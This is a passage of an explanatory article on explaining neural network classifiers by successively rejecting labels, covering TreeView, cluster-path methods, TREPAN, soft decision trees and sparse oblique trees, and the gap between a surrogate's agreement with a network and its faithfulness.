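# Explaining neural network classifiers by the successive rejection of labels

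## What does it mean to explain a prediction by rejecting the other labels?

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and picks one answer from a fixed list of labels, or classes. Many classifiers are neural networks, whose predictions are hard to explain because each one is calculated from what may be millions of learned numbers. One way to explain such a prediction is by elimination. The explanation starts with all the labels, removes unlikely ones a few at a time, and ends when only the predicted label remains. *TreeView* (Thiagarajan, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2016) describes this as the "iterative rejection of unlikely class labels", and other researchers have produced similar explanations using quite different methods.

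### From the input to the probabilities

A neural network computes in layers. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each neuron in the first hidden layer combines those numbers into one new number, called the neuron's activation for that input. Each later hidden layer does the same with the activations of the layer before it. The last hidden layer represents the photograph as a list of activations, which we call z.

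Then comes the final linear layer. It holds one list of weights for each label, multiplies that list with z entry by entry, and adds up the products. The sum is the label's logit, its raw score. (Many networks also add a constant for each label, which changes nothing in what follows.) Logits can be of any size and either sign, so a last function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

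P(label) = exp(logit of that label) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all labels

The divisor is the same for every label, so it cancels when we compare two labels. The difference between their log-probabilities is therefore the difference between their logits. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) builds its comparison of language models on this fact. The odds of cat against dog thus depend only on the logits of cat and dog. If the logit of car doubled, the probabilities of cat and dog would both change, but their ratio would stay the same.

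### A photograph of a cat

Suppose a network with four labels gives a photograph logits of 2.86 for cat, 1.61 for dog, 0.41 for car and 0 for truck. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog, 0.06 for car and 0.04 for truck, so the prediction is cat.

To explain a prediction by rejection, we first group the labels into animals and vehicles and add up the probabilities in each group, which gives 0.90 for animals and 0.10 for vehicles. We reject the vehicles, leaving cat and dog. Cat's share of the remaining 0.90 is 0.70 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.78 and dog's is 0.20 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.22, so we reject dog. Multiplying the probabilities of the two branches we kept, 0.90 × 0.78, gives the 0.70 that the network originally assigned to cat.

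The candidate set contains the labels not yet rejected, and a rejection step removes one or more labels from it. Here the candidate set shrinks from four labels to two and then to one. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) defines the general process as a series of nested sets U₀ ⊃ U₁ ⊃ … ⊃ U_T, where U₀ contains every label and U_T only the predicted one. Step t compares the labels that remain, U_t, with the labels it rejects, which are in U_{t−1} but not in U_t. The definition doesn't fix the number of steps. With a thousand labels, rejecting them one at a time takes 999 steps, and halving the set each time takes about ten. Rejecting all the other labels at once takes a single step, but the explanation then has to compare one label with 999 others together. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues doubt that anyone would learn much from the evidence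 for one disease against a hundred thousand others.

The definition also doesn't determine how to group the labels, and neither does the arithmetic. Suppose we group cat with car and dog with truck. The first pair has probability 0.76 and the second 0.24. Within the first pair, cat has probability 0.70 ÷ 0.76 = 0.92, and 0.76 × 0.92 is again 0.70. This tree fits the network's output exactly as well as the sensible one. If there is a right order in which to reject labels, it must come from something other than the four probabilities, such as the network's hidden layers or what a reader finds natural.

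### Hard and soft traversal

The groups in the example form a label tree. Its leaves are single labels, its inner nodes are groups of labels, and each branch has a probability. The tree can produce a prediction in two ways. Hard traversal starts at the top and takes the most likely branch at each node until it reaches a leaf. Soft traversal multiplies the branch probabilities along every path and picks the leaf with the largest product. For the cat photograph, the products are 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, so both methods predict cat.

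Hard and soft traversal need not agree. If the network gives a second photograph cat 0.30, dog 0.25, car 0.40 and truck 0.05, the animals together have 0.55, so hard traversal rejects the vehicles and ends at cat, although car was the network's first choice. Soft traversal chooses car, because its product, 0.45 × 0.89 = 0.40, is the largest. *NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) recommends soft traversal because a confident decision low in the tree can outweigh an uncertain one at the top. In a survey of models that combine neural networks with decision trees, Li, Song and colleagues (2022) list the inability to recover from one wrong decision among the persistent weaknesses of ordinary decision trees.

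With soft traversal, though, an explanation can reject the more likely branch. For the second photograph, the path to car starts by rejecting the animals, although they were more likely at that point. Hard traversal always rejects the less likely branch, but it may end at a label that the network didn't predict.

### Two kinds of tree

One label tree applies to every input, so it describes the whole classifier, and the explanation of a single prediction is one path through it. For a photograph of a truck, the explanation would follow the other branch of the same tree, rejecting first the animals and then car. Instead of using a fixed tree, a method can also choose the candidate sets separately for each input, so two photographs of cats may have different sequences of rejections.

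Labels also drop out along the way in an ordinary decision tree. Its inner nodes hold tests on features of the input, typically of the form "is feature j larger than this threshold?", and its leaves hold labels. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of relevant work in philosophy and psychology, has a toy table of arthropods that can serve as an example. Spiders have eight legs; beetles, bees and flies have six. Of these four, only bees have a stinger. Beetles have two eyes, while flies and bees have five. For an animal with six legs, no stinger and five eyes, the test on legs removes spider, the test for a stinger removes bee, and the count of eyes removes beetle, which leaves fly.

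In a decision tree of this sort, a label drops out of the candidate set when no leaf below the current node carries it. The same label may sit on several leaves, and some tests remove no label, so the rejections are a by-product of the tests. In a label tree, every label has exactly one leaf and every step is a rejection. The decision tree has the advantage that the test that causes a rejection also gives the reason for it. The label tree's split of 0.90 against 0.10 between animals and vehicles has no reason attached, so a method that uses a label tree has to find one elsewhere.

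### What a saliency map leaves out

The more familiar way to explain an image classifier is the saliency map, a heat map over the input that marks the regions that most influenced the prediction. For the cat photograph, it might highlight the ears and whiskers. It would not show that dog came second with 0.20, or that the network gave the vehicles very little probability. Wan and colleagues object that when a picture is misclassified, nobody can tell from a saliency map whether the network confused an animal with a vehicle or merely one breed of dog with another.

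Maps for different labels can also look alike. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows nearly identical maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" in one photograph of a dog. *CASE* (2025) treats such overlap as a common fault of saliency methods and tries to correct it by removing from a label's map whatever it shares with the labels that the network most often confuses with that label.

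That repair is one of several, so the contrast with saliency is less sharp than it seems. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) describes heat maps that explain why the network predicted one label rather than a particular other. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, divide the difference between two labels' logits among automatically extracted visual concepts. These methods cover one losing label at a time, chosen by the user. A sequence of rejections covers all the losing labels and orders them, usually with the remote alternatives first and the near misses last.

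### Why anyone would want a list of rejections

The case for explaining by elimination rests largely on the claim that when people ask why something happened, they want to know why it happened instead of something else. In *Contrastive Explanation*, the philosopher Peter Lipton defended the view that to explain a phenomenon is to give its causes. He therefore had to say why most causes of an event do not explain it. The oxygen in the room is as much a cause of a fire as the spark, yet normally only the spark explains the fire. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton answers that a why-question usually contains a comparison. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India had one when other drought-stricken countries did not. The government's failure to store food might explain that difference. Lipton calls the event that happened the fact and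 the alternative that did not happen the foil.

Miller found support for this across the research he surveyed and called it perhaps the most important point for explainable AI. A contrast is also easier to explain than a fact on its own. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) gives the example of a spout, which is enough to explain why a vessel is a teapot rather than a vase, but not enough on its own to explain why it is a teapot.

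Alvarez-Melis and colleagues take medical diagnosis as their model for rejecting labels in stages. In one of their examples, a fever rules out a cold and leaves bronchitis or pneumonia, and chills then favour pneumonia. In another, a doctor first explains why the illness is viral and not bacterial, and then which virus it is. They conclude that an explanation should give a reason against every alternative and should do so in simple components.

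Van Bouwel and Weber, whose objection Miller reports, hold that some why-questions have no foil, even an implicit one. Someone who asks out of curiosity wants to know how a thing came about, and a list of things that did not come about will not help much. Giving a reason against every alternative is also in some tension with Miller's survey, where he argues that people want a small selection of causes and find complete explanations a burden. Someone who took the animal in the photograph for a dog has only that foil in mind and does not need the step that rejects the vehicles. The best reply is probably that the program seldom has information about which foil its user has in mind, and Miller concedes that asking may be infeasible. A sequence of rejections includes the right contrast somewhere, and the user can go straight to the step that rejects "dog".

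Lipton also argues that we can't explain why the fact occurred rather than the foil by explaining the fact and adding that its occurrence ruled out the foil. If we could, the same explanation would work for every foil, but steroids may explain why a runner beat a clean rival without explaining why he beat another user. It is easy to make this mistake with softmax probabilities. Because they sum to 1, a high probability for cat guarantees a low one for dog, but it doesn't explain why dog was rejected. By Lipton's standard, a rejection step is an explanation only when it cites something that distinguishes the labels it keeps from those it rejects.

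### Agreement and faithfulness

Many methods take the rejections from a surrogate rather than from the network itself. A surrogate is a simpler model, often a decision tree, that is trained to imitate the network and shown to people in its place. The obvious test of a surrogate is the share of inputs on which it gives the same label as the network, which most of the literature calls fidelity. Fidelity differs from faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and they distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation.

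Low agreement counts against faithfulness. Where a surrogate outputs "dog" and the network outputs "cat", the surrogate's path cannot be how the network arrived at "cat", and Rudin points out that a surrogate with 90% agreement is wrong about one input in ten. High agreement is much weaker evidence for faithfulness, because the inference assumes that two models which make the same predictions also reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg find this assumption behind much of the work on evaluation. In Rudin's counterexample from criminal justice, a model uses age and criminal record to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both features are correlated with race in the data she discusses, so a surrogate that uses race could match the model's predictions fairly well while giving a false reason for them.

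Chlenski and colleagues measured a gap of this kind between language models. They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages, then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how far the answer shifted. For the typical pair of models, the log-odds of one accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, while the effects of the deletions on one accounted for 45% of the variation in the effects on the other. The results show that similar answers can rest on different parts of the input, but the figures do not carry over to surrogate trees because no model in the study had been trained to imitate another.

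Researchers nonetheless check agreement far more often. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications with measures for evaluating explanations. For surrogates, it lists 34 references on faithfulness to the network's outputs and three on faithfulness to its internals. But matching the outputs doesn't establish the order in which labels are rejected. In the cat photograph example, with soft traversal, the tree that separates animals from vehicles and the tree that pairs cat with car both reproduce the network's probabilities on every input, yet they reject the labels in different orders.

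## How does TreeView find rejections in a network's hidden layers?

TreeView, which Thiagarajan and colleagues presented at a workshop at the NIPS machine-learning conference in December 2016, derives rejections from the activations of a hidden layer rather than from the network's output. It is applied to a trained network and leaves it unchanged. It covers only fully connected networks, in which each neuron combines all the activations of the previous layer.

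### From neurons to a decision tree

Suppose a network that classifies photographs as cat, dog, car or truck has a hidden layer of six neurons, and we have eight training photographs, two for each label. We run them through the network and write the activations in a table, with a row for each neuron and a column for each photograph.

Thiagarajan and colleagues first cluster the rows of the table into K groups of neurons, which they call factors, because a network often spreads one aspect of its input over several neurons. The neurons in a factor have similar activations across the training set, so each factor should represent one aspect of the input. In our example, K = 3 and each factor is a pair of neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 have activations near 0.9 for every animal and near 0.1 for every vehicle. Neurons 3 and 4 have activations near 0.9 only for cats, and neurons 5 and 6 only for trucks.

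The next step clusters the photographs, separately for each factor. Using only the activations of that factor's neurons, it divides the training inputs into L groups. With L = 2, each factor has one group of photographs with high activations and one with low activations. A photograph thus belongs to one group per factor, and the list of its K groups is its meta-feature:

| Photographs | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
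|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | high | high | low |
| Dogs | high | low | low |
| Cars | low | low | low |
| Trucks | low | low | high |

Each photograph's six activations have been reduced to a meta-feature with three entries, each of which can take two values. At most 2³ = 8 different meta-features are possible, and four occur here.

TreeView then trains K random forests, one for each factor. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on an answer. Each forest learns to predict from the raw input which of its factor's groups the input belongs to. A forest can rank the input's attributes by how much they contribute to its predictions, which connects its factor to attributes an analyst can recognise. The forests also supply the meta-feature of any new input. Finally, a single decision tree learns to predict the label from the meta-feature.

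For a new photograph of a cat, the forests should return high, high and low. If the tree tests factor 1 at its root, the result "high" rejects car and truck. Testing factor 2 then rejects dog, and the path ends at cat. TreeView draws the path as a grid with a column for each label and a row for each factor tested, and shows the highest-ranked input attributes for each factor.

The tree could also have started with factor 2. Only cats are high there, so one test would have rejected dog, car and truck together. The choice depends on the rule for growing the tree, which usually favours the test that leaves the labels least mixed. If we measure mixing by entropy, factor 1 is the better start, because it leaves 1 bit of uncertainty on average and factor 2 leaves 1.19. If we measure it by Gini impurity, the chance that two random draws from a group have different labels, all three factors tie at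 0.5. The same hidden layer can therefore produce an explanation with one or two rejection steps.

### Patches of sky, grass and cement

Thiagarajan and colleagues demonstrated TreeView on much simpler data than photographs of cats. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Image Segmentation* (1990) contains 2,310 patches of 3 × 3 pixels, drawn at random from seven outdoor images. The classifier receives 19 numbers describing each patch, such as its position in the image, the contrast between neighbouring pixels and the average amount of red. One of these, the number of pixels, is always 9, so it carries no information. A companion version, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (Image Segmentation)* (1990), lists the seven labels: brickface, sky, foliage, cement, window, path and grass.

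The network had three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 neurons. Thiagarajan and colleagues give accuracies of 96% and 94% as evidence that the surrogate doesn't sacrifice accuracy for simplicity. The higher figure is probably the network's and the lower one the surrogate's, though they don't say so. Both figures measure how often a model's labels are correct, so they limit how often the two models can disagree but don't measure it. In describing the demonstration, they don't give K, L or which of the three layers they clustered. They also don't say whether the decision tree learned the true labels or the network's predictions, which matters for a surrogate because only the predictions include the network's mistakes.

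In the first TreeView example, a patch that the network classified correctly, the factor at the root rejected grass, path, sky and window at once. Rejecting cement took three more factors. This left brickface and foliage, so the correct label must be one of these. If it was brickface, the order of rejection looks natural, since cement resembles brick more than sky or grass does.

In the other example, the network misclassified a patch of window. The factors never clearly separated window from foliage, so the explanation ended with both labels still in the candidate set. This display is probably more useful to a developer, because it identifies the two labels behind the mistake and its attribute rankings can help locate the cause.

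### Weak points

TreeView counts a label as rejected when a factor's activations "clearly" discriminate it from the true label, but Thiagarajan and colleagues set no threshold for this. Rejections are easy to identify in the toy network because its activations are either near 0.9 or near 0.1. Suppose instead that factor 2's activations ranged from 0.5 to 0.9 for cats and from 0.1 to 0.6 for dogs. Analysts could then disagree about whether to reject dog at this step or wait for another factor. A stricter or looser standard could likewise have changed the number of factors it took to reject cement.

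The rule also requires the true label, which Thiagarajan and colleagues assume is known. A developer reviewing a classifier's mistakes on labelled data has that label, but a doctor with a new patient has only the prediction. Using the predicted label instead would probably work. If a factor fails to separate window from foliage, it fails whichever of the two the rule starts from, so both labels would still remain at the end. The display wouldn't show which was right.

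A more serious problem is that TreeView relies on two layers of surrogates, forests that approximate the grouping of the activations and a decision tree that approximates the classification. It computes the whole path for a new input from these surrogates, without using the network's own activations for that input. If the forest for factor 2 wrongly puts a photograph of a cat in the low group, the path will end at dog, even if neurons 3 and 4 were both at 0.9 and the network's answer was cat. The attribute rankings are also indirect, because they describe what a forest relies on across many inputs. A high rank for hue doesn't show what hue a particular patch has or which label that hue favoured.

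The order of the rows comes from the decision tree and does not correspond to an order in the network. As Thiagarajan and colleagues define it, TreeView clusters the neurons of one layer, and neurons in the same layer do not depend on one another.

The evidence for TreeView is one small dataset and two worked examples, with no test on users. A decision tree fitted directly to the 19 attributes, the more common kind of surrogate, would have been an informative comparison because those attributes are already readable. If that tree had matched the network as well as TreeView did, there would be little reason to use the hidden layer.

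### One group in every layer

Several later methods also replace activations with group membership, but they assign a group at each layer, so the sequence of groups follows the network from input to output.

*YASENN* (Zharov, Korzhenkov and colleagues, 2018) fits one small decision tree to each layer except the last, counting the raw input as a layer. Together, the trees predict the network's logits, starting from the average logits over the training set. The first tree uses the raw input to predict how far each example's logits differ from that average, the second uses the activations of the first hidden layer to predict the remaining error, and so on through the network. Each input ends up in one leaf of every tree. Its path is the list of those leaf numbers, which Zharov and colleagues call a discretized stream.

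The trees are linked this way because a single tree with access to every layer might use only the last activations, which are closest to the output, and separate trees might all learn the same thing.

Readers can't interpret the leaf numbers, so YASENN needs another model, the inspector, to describe what the inputs on a stream have in common. In a test on film reviews, trees with two, two and four leaves produced all 16 possible streams. Two of them led to a confident prediction of "positive". The inspector associated one with words of praise and the other mainly with the absence of negative words. Zharov and colleagues suggest trusting the network less when it relies on the absence of words. The trees matched the network's label for all the training reviews on the praise stream and for 94% of those on the other.

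They also fitted trees to the handwritten digits that a network had misclassified and found a stream of images that look like both 4 and 9. The network gave one of these images a probability of 0.44 for 9 and 0.42 for 4. This resembles TreeView's confusion of window and foliage, although here the softmax probabilities alone would have revealed it.

YASENN's trees predict the logits, so Zharov and colleagues can measure the error for each input and decline to explain, for example, the 5% with the largest errors. TreeView lacks this safeguard. Zharov and colleagues acknowledge that the number of possible streams grows multiplicatively, and they did not try to maximise agreement with the network.

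*PathFinder* (İrsoy and Alpaydın, 2022) clusters the activations of each layer directly, without trees. It draws the results as a Sankey diagram, where the width of each band shows how many inputs pass from one cluster to another. In the paper's digit classifier, four paths covered 97.3% of the training images of zero. The paths correspond to four styles of handwriting and meet in a single cluster in the last hidden layer.

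### Cluster Paths

*Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) builds on PathFinder and adds ways to measure how good the paths are. It runs the training inputs through the network, records the activations at selected layers, and uses k-means to find a chosen number of cluster centres in each layer. For a new input, it finds the centre nearest to the input's activations at each selected layer. If these are centres 2, 5 and 1, the path is 2→5→1. The path comes from the network's activations for that input and doesn't use TreeView's forests.

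They use four measures. Complexity is the number of possible paths, found by multiplying together the number of clusters in each layer. Purity is the share of inputs whose label is the most common one on their path. Path agreement is the share of layers at which an input stays in the same cluster after a change such as added noise. For the fourth measure, they train a random forest to predict the network's output from the path alone. They call the share of correct predictions decision-alignment faithfulness, although it measures only agreement between the forest and the network.

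To test whether the paths reveal what a network relies on, Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a network on images with a deliberate shortcut. Most of the cat photographs had a red patch, and most of the dog photographs had a blue one. The network's accuracy was 96.5% on test images with the same pattern and 54% when the colours were random, so it had learned the colours. Two paths reflected this, with a blue patch in 4,576 of the 4,578 images on one and a red patch in 4,567 of the 4,572 images on the other. A third path held 847 images with patches of assorted colours, about half of them cats and half dogs.

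This is better evidence than a plausible-looking example because the experimenters knew the right answer in advance. But it is also an easy case, since two labels and one overwhelming cue should produce well-separated clusters, and saliency maps also found the patches.

The experiment with hair colour is harder to interpret. A network sorted photographs of celebrities into five labels: bald, black, blond, brown and grey. Kroeger and Bindschaedler clustered three inner layers and the final layer of logits, with five clusters in each. The forest matched the network's label for 78% of the inputs when it used only the inner layers, 71% with only the final layer, and 81% with the whole path. With 15 clusters in the final layer, the match for the whole path rose to about 90%.

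The 71% is surprisingly low, because the network's prediction is the label with the largest logit and can be read from the five logits without error. Clustering replaces those logits with the nearest of five centres, which discards enough information to lose the prediction in 29% of cases. The rise from 81% to 90% comes entirely from describing the output more finely, so it does not help explain the inner layers. The 78% is therefore more informative about how the network reaches its answer than the 90% in the paper's abstract.

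The paths are also sensitive to small changes in the image. Kroeger and Bindschaedler rotated the photographs by up to 10°, shifted them by up to 5% and rescaled them by up to 10%. In this test, accuracy fell from 100% on the unaltered photographs to 90%, and path agreement fell to 77%. Most of the fall in path agreement came from the shift, which alone reduced it to 81%. The researchers regard the paths as an early warning that the network's internal representation is changing before its predictions do. They may be right, but a tiny change in activations can also move an input near the boundary between two clusters from one to the other, and the reader would get a different explanation for practically the same photograph.

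They ran a larger test on a vision transformer with a thousand labels. This type of network processes an image as a sequence of patches. They clustered four of its layers, which allowed 800,000 paths, but only 28,712 occurred among 150,000 images. The thousand most common paths covered 47% of the images. A language model then compared groups of images whose paths differed at a single layer and named the differences, such as "clear-sky backdrop" against "cloudy backgrounds".

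An unusual path can also signal that no label fits, whereas a sequence of rejections must end at one of the known labels, even for an image of something the network has never encountered. Kroeger and Bindschaedler adapted their method to detect such foreign images and set it to accept 95% of the familiar ones. On average, it wrongly accepted 6% to 7% of the foreign images, compared with 21% to 72% for a detector that used the highest softmax probability.

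### Do labels still drop out along these paths?

None of these later methods lists rejected labels as TreeView does. Their paths group inputs that the network processes in similar ways, and two paths may lead to the same label. One path to "grey hair" contained colour-tinted photographs of men and women, while another contained photographs of men in formal suits. We can learn something about the network from the difference between these paths, but it doesn't rule out the labels "black hair" or "blond hair".

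One could still derive rejections from the paths. In YASENN, the running total after each tree estimates every label's logit, so one could reject the labels with the lowest totals layer by layer. These totals would describe the chain of trees more than the layers themselves, because each tree only corrects the error that the earlier ones left. With Cluster Paths, one could take the training inputs that share the first few clusters of a path and keep only the labels that occur among them as candidates. Each further cluster can only make this group of inputs smaller, so a rejected label cannot return.

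The images with coloured patches show that whether a label counts as rejected depends on the threshold. The paths for red patches (1→0→0→0) and assorted colours (1→0→0→2) differ only at the last layer. Together they contain 5,419 images, of which 472, or 9%, show dogs. If we reject a label only when it disappears completely, dog is still a candidate at the end of the red path, where 41 images show dogs. If we reject any label below 10%, dog is rejected by the third cluster, but it returns at the end of the path for assorted colours, where 51% of the images show dogs. TreeView's lack of a threshold is therefore a problem for these methods too, and with a threshold above zero the candidate set may grow again.

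The clearest rejections are in an experiment by İrsoy and Alpaydın, who gave a recurrent network the position of a pen, step by step, as someone wrote a digit. They clustered the network's activations after every step. Early on, many examples of 2, 3 and 7 shared a cluster, since all three digits have a rounded stroke at the top right. As the pen continued downward, the sevens separated into their own cluster. The twos and threes stayed together until the stroke could no longer become a 2, and then the threes separated. For a 3, the candidate set therefore shrinks from {2, 3, 7} to {2, 3} to {3}, and the shape of the stroke explains each step. However, the order of these rejections comes from the movement of the pen, and a network that receives a whole photograph at once has no such order in its input.

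## How can an ordinary decision tree be made to imitate the network?

TreeView puts several random forests between the input and its decision tree. A more common approach is to ignore the hidden layers and train a single decision tree to predict the same labels as the network. We run a set of inputs through the network, record its predictions, and fit the tree to these predictions as if they were the true labels.

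### Labels that a path can still reach

As in the arthropod example, a path rejects a label when it turns away from the last leaf with that label. If a label has several leaves, this can take a while. Here is a small tree for our four labels:

- Outdoors?
  - No: whiskers? If yes, cat; if no, dog.
  - Yes: visible wheels?
    - Yes: cargo bed? If yes, truck; if no, car.
    - No: taller than a person?
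      - Yes: truck.
      - No: whiskers? If yes, cat; if no, dog.

A photograph of a dog in a garden takes this path:

| Test | Result | Candidate set afterwards | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors? | yes | cat, dog, car, truck | none |
| Visible wheels? | no | cat, dog, truck | car |
| Taller than a person? | no | cat, dog | truck |
| Whiskers? | no | dog | cat |

Truck has two leaves because some trucks stand in long grass that hides their wheels. If the test for wheels finds none, it therefore rejects car but not truck, and the remaining labels are an odd group: cat, dog and truck. If the dog is indoors, the first test rejects car and truck together. The groups depend on where the leaves are in the tree, and may not match anyone's idea of which labels belong together.

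A leaf often contains inputs with different labels. *ReasonX* (2026) describes trees whose leaves hold a probability for each label, so we have to decide which labels count as present, for example only the most likely one at each leaf. For surrogate trees, it also gives each leaf its own fidelity, the estimated probability that the network makes the same prediction as the tree for inputs that end there. This is useful because a tree with high overall agreement can still have a few leaves where it often disagrees with the network.

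### TREPAN: using the network to label new inputs

A decision tree runs short of data as it grows. If we start with 1,000 training examples and every test splits them in half, a node five levels down has only about 31 examples for choosing the next test. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, avoided this shortage by using the network to label as many new inputs as the tree needed.

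To choose a test at a node, the TREPAN algorithm generates artificial inputs that satisfy all the earlier tests on the path, and the network labels them. In the original experiments, TREPAN considered at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each test. It draws each feature's value separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, so it can generate combinations that never occur in practice, such as an eight-legged animal with feathers. The tree then has to imitate the network on these inputs too, even though they may not matter to anyone.

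TREPAN can combine several features in an m-of-n test, which an input passes if it meets at least m of the n listed conditions. A cat can pass the test "at least two of whiskers, pointed ears and a long tail" even if its tail is out of view. An ordinary tree would need several tests to do the same.

The algorithm also chooses which part of the tree to extend next. It picks the leaf with the highest value of

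reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. A leaf with a reach of 0.30 and a fidelity of 0.80 scores 0.06. It comes before a leaf with a reach of 0.05 and a fidelity of 0.50, which scores only 0.025, because extending it could correct more disagreements. TREPAN stops extending a leaf once it is confident that nearly all the inputs there have the same label. It stops altogether when the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 tests.

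They compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learned its trees directly from the true labels:

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN's agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

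TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. They were also smaller. For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees had 10 tests on average, compared with 155 for C4.5's. Imitating a network was thus a better way to get a small, accurate tree than learning from the data alone. The trees were less reliable as explanations of the network. The one for promoters disagreed with the network on about one input in seven.

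Craven and Shavlik obtained these results on networks that were tiny by today's standards, with a single hidden layer of at most 40 neurons. Most of the tasks were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a stretch of DNA codes for a protein. With two labels, a path contains only one rejection, so we can learn little from these experiments about how well TREPAN would explain a choice among many labels.

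### Soft decision trees

Li and colleagues report that several later methods replaced the m-of-n tests with ordinary ones, but conclude that typical decision trees are not expressive enough to imitate deep networks. An ordinary test compares one feature with a threshold, which works well if a single feature is decisive. In *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification* (2026), decision trees classified quadratic equations ax² + bx + c = 0 by whether their roots were real or complex. Given the ratio b²/ac, they were right every time and learned a threshold close to 4, as algebra predicts. A single pixel is far less informative about a photograph than this ratio is about the roots.

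Restricting the tree to a small region doesn't solve the problem. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) fitted surrogate models to a network's behaviour near one input. The match between an ordinary tree and the network levelled off or declined once the network had more than two or three layers. Trees with gradual tests on many features at once matched these deeper networks much better.

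Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, had used tests of this kind to classify handwritten digits. At each inner node, the probability of taking the right branch is

p = σ(β(w · x + b))

Here x is the list of pixel values, w is the node's filter, which has one learned weight per pixel, and b is a learned constant. The node calculates w · x + b in the same way that a final layer calculates a logit. The function σ(a) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵃ) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A larger factor β makes the decision less gradual. If w · x + b is 2, the probability of going right is 0.88 with β = 1 and 0.998 with β = 3. Because each weight matches a pixel, we can display the filter as an image and see which areas push a digit toward the left or right branch.

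Each leaf holds a fixed probability for every label. The tree uses soft traversal to find the leaf with the highest path probability and outputs that leaf's probabilities. Averaging over all the leaves gave slightly better accuracy, but Frosst and Hinton decided against it because the explanation would then involve every filter in the tree. When the output comes from one leaf, the explanation is the filters on the path to that leaf and the direction taken at each.

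All the nodes were trained together by gradient descent, as in a neural network. The training targets combined the true labels with the network's output probabilities, which contain additional information. For example, an image may be labelled 3, while the network gives it a probability of 0.8 for 3 and 0.15 for 8, which indicates that this 3 resembles an 8.

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the network was 99.21% accurate. A soft tree with eight levels reached at most 94.45% when Frosst and Hinton trained it on the true labels alone, and 96.76% when they also used the network's probabilities. The probabilities closed almost half of the gap, but the tree still made about four times as many mistakes as the network. In a test on printed capital letters, the probabilities closed only about a sixth of the gap. The tree improved from 78.0% to 81.0%, while the group of networks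 it learned from reached 95.9%.

Frosst and Hinton drew a smaller, four-level tree and marked the likely digits on each branch. At one of the lowest nodes, only 3 and 8 remain. Its filter detects ink in the two places where extra strokes would close the open ends of a 3 and turn it into an 8. The node rejects 3 if there is ink in these places and 8 if they are blank. This meets Lipton's requirement that an explanation cite a difference between the fact and the foil. Higher up, a filter has to separate groups of digits, and there may be no stroke that every digit in one group has and every digit in the other lacks.

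The soft tree never rejects a label completely, because its leaves give every digit some probability, however small. The node for 3 and 8 shows only two candidates because the drawing leaves out unlikely digits.

Frosst and Hinton also say that their tree "works in a completely different way" from the network. They don't claim that the network separates 3 from 8 by looking at those two places, or that it does so last. They propose using the tree instead of the network whenever an explanation is essential. The explanation then describes the model that made the decision, but that model is less accurate than the network.

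### Sparse oblique trees

Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2022), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, kept most of the network and imitated only its last layers. They used VGG16, a network that computes 8,192 activations from a photograph and then turns them into logits with three fully connected layers. They trained it on 16 labels from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Like the last three layers, their tree takes the 8,192 activations as its input, and it predicts the label from them. Unlike TreeView, it uses the network's own activations for the photograph being classified.

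The tree is oblique, so each test uses a weighted sum of activations instead of a single activation. It is sparse because the training method penalises weights and drives most of them to zero. Hada and colleagues trained it on the true labels, but the network misclassified only 0.2% of the training photographs, so its predictions would have been almost the same as those labels.

The chosen tree had 19 tests and used 1,366 of the activations. It mislabelled 7.9% of the test photographs, compared with 6.8% for the network. An ordinary tree trained on the same activations had 1,381 nodes and mislabelled 21.2%, because testing one feature at a time was not enough to come close to the network's accuracy, even with the network's own features.

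The chosen tree had 20 leaves for 16 labels, so some labels had more than one leaf. In a similar experiment with digits, the tree had 14 leaves, and 2, 6, 7 and 9 each appeared twice. For the photographs, a heavier penalty on the weights produced a tree with exactly one leaf per label, in which every test rejects at least one label. This tree used only 408 activations, but its error rose to 9.6%.

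The groups in this last tree seem to follow the backgrounds of the photographs. Bald eagle is grouped with killer whale, coral reef, speedboat and container ship, while goose is grouped with lion and white wolf. School bus and fire engine share a group with airliner and warplane. Hada and colleagues suspect that the network might therefore misclassify an eagle standing on a road. If the tree rejects the label "goose" long before "speedboat", it could be showing a weakness of the network rather than a fault in the tree.

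### Changing the activations inside the network

The weights in a sparse oblique tree show which activations matter for a label. Suppose the last test before the leaves for cat and dog is

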